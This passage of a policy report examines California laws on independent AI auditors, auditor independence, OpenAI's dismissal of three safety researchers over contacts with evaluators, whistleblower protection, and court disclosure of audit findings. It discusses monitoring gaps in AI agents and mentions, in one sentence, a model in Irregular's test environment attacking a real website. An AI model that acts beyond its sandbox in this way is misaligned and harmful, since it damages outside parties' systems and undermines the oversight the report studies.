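The other law creates a category of auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", or verifiers. The agency must consider their technical skill, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. Verifiers may charge market rates, but their pay may not depend on the results. Each must report yearly to the agency and the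 legislature on its methods and on any changes to its funding that affect its independence. The report does not have to include what the verifier found at any company.

SB 813 does not require any developer to hire a verifier. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model, unless the injured person proved otherwise.

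That presumption would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, but a lenient certificate would have greatly benefited them and disadvantaged anyone their agents harmed. Under the enacted law, the AI company could show the court its favourable audit, and the haulage firm could reply that the auditor had never looked at the agents involved. This seems fairer to the firm, though it gives companies less reason to hire a verifier voluntarily.

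### Advising on a safeguard and judging it later

Suppose the evaluator that found the gap in June had also written the code to close it, and the code failed. The AI company could say it had followed expert advice, and the evaluator could reply that running the monitor was the company's job. If the same evaluator then tested the repaired monitor, it would have to decide whether to criticise its own work.

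In financial auditing, a company's managers prepare its accounts and take responsibility for them, while the auditor gives an opinion on whether they are fair. The auditor may point out a weak control and recommend a better one, but the managers choose the remedy and answer for it. The American ban on selling consulting to audit clients also bars auditors from keeping a client's books, designing its financial information systems or acting as its management.

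Similarly, AB 1405 may require auditors to suggest corrections but bars them from auditing anything they "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the company. An auditor could therefore recommend that a monitor cover every agent, then return a year later to check that it does, but someone else would have to check the monitor's rules if the auditor had written them. Goodfire, which helps OpenAI correct undesirable behaviour during training, could probably not carry out a covered audit of those corrections either.

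In many cases, it will be less clear whether an evaluator helped to design a remedy. An evaluator who comments on three drafts of a new rule arguably has. During METR's March pilot, Anthropic closed a gap within a day of hearing about it, and repairs that fast usually require detailed discussion of the remedy. Evaluators should be allowed to help, because a strict ban on such discussions would slow repairs and waste the knowledge of the people who understand the fault best. But another organisation should be required to test the result, and the company should record who proposed the remedy and who approved it, so that responsibility is clear if it fails.

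### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators rely on the host's staff to tell them what the records leave out, and those staff may have more to lose than the evaluators. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026.

OpenAI suspected the three dismissed researchers of leaking the internal designs of its models to an outside safety researcher, as The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports. In September, its security team asked all three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to the outside researcher to disappear. The Free Press Journal names that researcher as Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face incident. The dismissed researchers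 deny leaking anything.

OpenAI says it fired the three researchers because they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it adds that the breach went beyond what the three have described in public. The company says it does not dismiss people for raising safety concerns. It has not said publicly what information they mishandled, and the researchers told The Wall Street Journal that they never received a written explanation.

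Korbak and Balesni both link their dismissals to their contact with evaluators. Korbak was METR's contact at OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. He says the company told him verbally that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says the company told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

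Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes a letter in which the three researchers say they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni, one of the three, had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and that the letter says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

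The two sides may be describing the same conduct differently. Korbak also told the Journal that OpenAI had objected to his using "unsanctioned channels". An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still do so in a way or on a subject the company has not approved. Outsiders can't judge whether Korbak did this, because OpenAI treats the details as a private employment matter.

The two sides also disagree about the effect on other employees. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC. Wang fears that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on" (The Hans India, *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*). OpenAI says that it encourages internal criticism and that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations.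 Twenty House Democrats have asked Altman to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

The evidence of fear is second-hand and comes from people in a dispute with the company. But the fear is plausible even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, because employees who do not know which contacts broke the rules may avoid all of them. The three also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. However, thezvi points out that the dismissals may make staff more cautious with the new evaluators.

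Clear written rules would help. An Anthropic employee who discussed model architecture with METR could still get into trouble, but would at least have known that the company had excluded the subject.

### What protects people who speak to an overseer

SB 53 protects employees from retaliation if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with authority to investigate. The law does not list private evaluators among these recipients. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

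An engineer who tells the attorney general about unmonitored agents has more protection than one who informally tells METR, but would still need reasonable cause to believe that the lack of monitoring posed a catastrophic risk or broke the law. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning colleagues that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Such a warning might be protected if it reached the right manager, and his conversations with METR probably would not be, though no court has settled either point.

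From 2029, AB 1405 protects a different group, the employees of registered auditors. An auditor may not stop its employees from reporting its violations to the authorities, or punish them for doing so. This would help a junior auditor whose boss deleted an awkward finding. It does not protect the audited company's engineers, or an auditor's employee who reports the audited company.

Nuclear workers have better protection, because federal law forbids their employers to punish them for giving the NRC information about suspected safety violations. The NRC's resident inspectors are government officials, so talking to them counts as talking to the regulator. California could get a similar result by adding embedded evaluators to the list in SB 53. Companies would object that an employee could then reveal trade secrets to a private organisation and call it whistleblowing. The law could address much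 of this objection by protecting only safety disclosures made to evaluators already bound to secrecy. Until the law changes, employees depend on whatever permission the company gives them.

### Can a court order the company to hand over the finding?

A finding redacted from the public report may still come out in court. The main precedent concerns Capital One, an American bank from which a hacker took data on about 100 million people in 2019. The bank's lawyers hired Mandiant, a security firm, to investigate. When customers sued, the bank argued that Mandiant's report was confidential because it had been prepared for lawsuits.

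In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the customers the report. The bank had a contract with Mandiant for this kind of work before the breach, and the court concluded that the bank would have commissioned a similar report even if nobody had sued. The bank had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

An embedded evaluator's report would be even harder to protect on these grounds, because routine quarterly reports are not written for a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues warn that courts may also be able to order the disclosure of incident reports and board minutes once a company shares them with evaluators. In the haulage case, the firm's lawyers could demand the June finding from the company or the evaluator. A confidentiality agreement would not normally override a court order, though the judge could limit who could read the trade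 secrets. The firm would therefore have a real chance of learning that the company had been warned, but only after the harm and probably after months of argument.

Companies could reasonably ask for a law that keeps evaluators' reports out of court, since they would then have less to fear from letting evaluators in. Most American states similarly shield doctors' reviews of one another's mistakes from malpractice suits, though patients can still obtain their medical records. A similar rule for AI would leave the haulage firm with the agent's logs but take away its best proof that the company knew about the gap. Lawmakers could reduce this unfairness by ending the protection for findings of serious problems that the company failed to fix by an agreed deadline.

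### Legal protection for evaluators

Adan and colleagues note that researchers who test models without an agreement risk losing access or receiving legal threats. This risk led to calls in 2024 for a "safe harbour", essentially a promise that companies will not sue or ban people who test their models in good faith.

Embedded evaluators have the host's permission to test its systems, but they face other risks. They might reveal a secret by accident, or have to pay lawyers to respond to a court's demand for documents. A test could also spread to someone else's computers, which the host can't give permission to test, as happened when a model in Irregular's test environment attacked a real website.

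Charnock and colleagues include legal protections among the terms that companies and evaluators should settle before work begins. An agreement could rule out lawsuits over honest mistakes, make the company pay the evaluator's costs when a court demands the evaluator's records, and let the evaluator tell the authorities about an imminent danger without breaching confidentiality. These terms would matter most to small nonprofits, which could spend much of a year's budget defending a case they eventually won.

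But an agreement binds only the people who sign it, so the haulage firm could still try to sue the evaluator. Only a law could prevent that, and a law granting complete immunity would leave the firm without a claim even against a reckless evaluator. A narrower law could protect evaluators who act in good faith and report what they find to someone with the authority to correct it.
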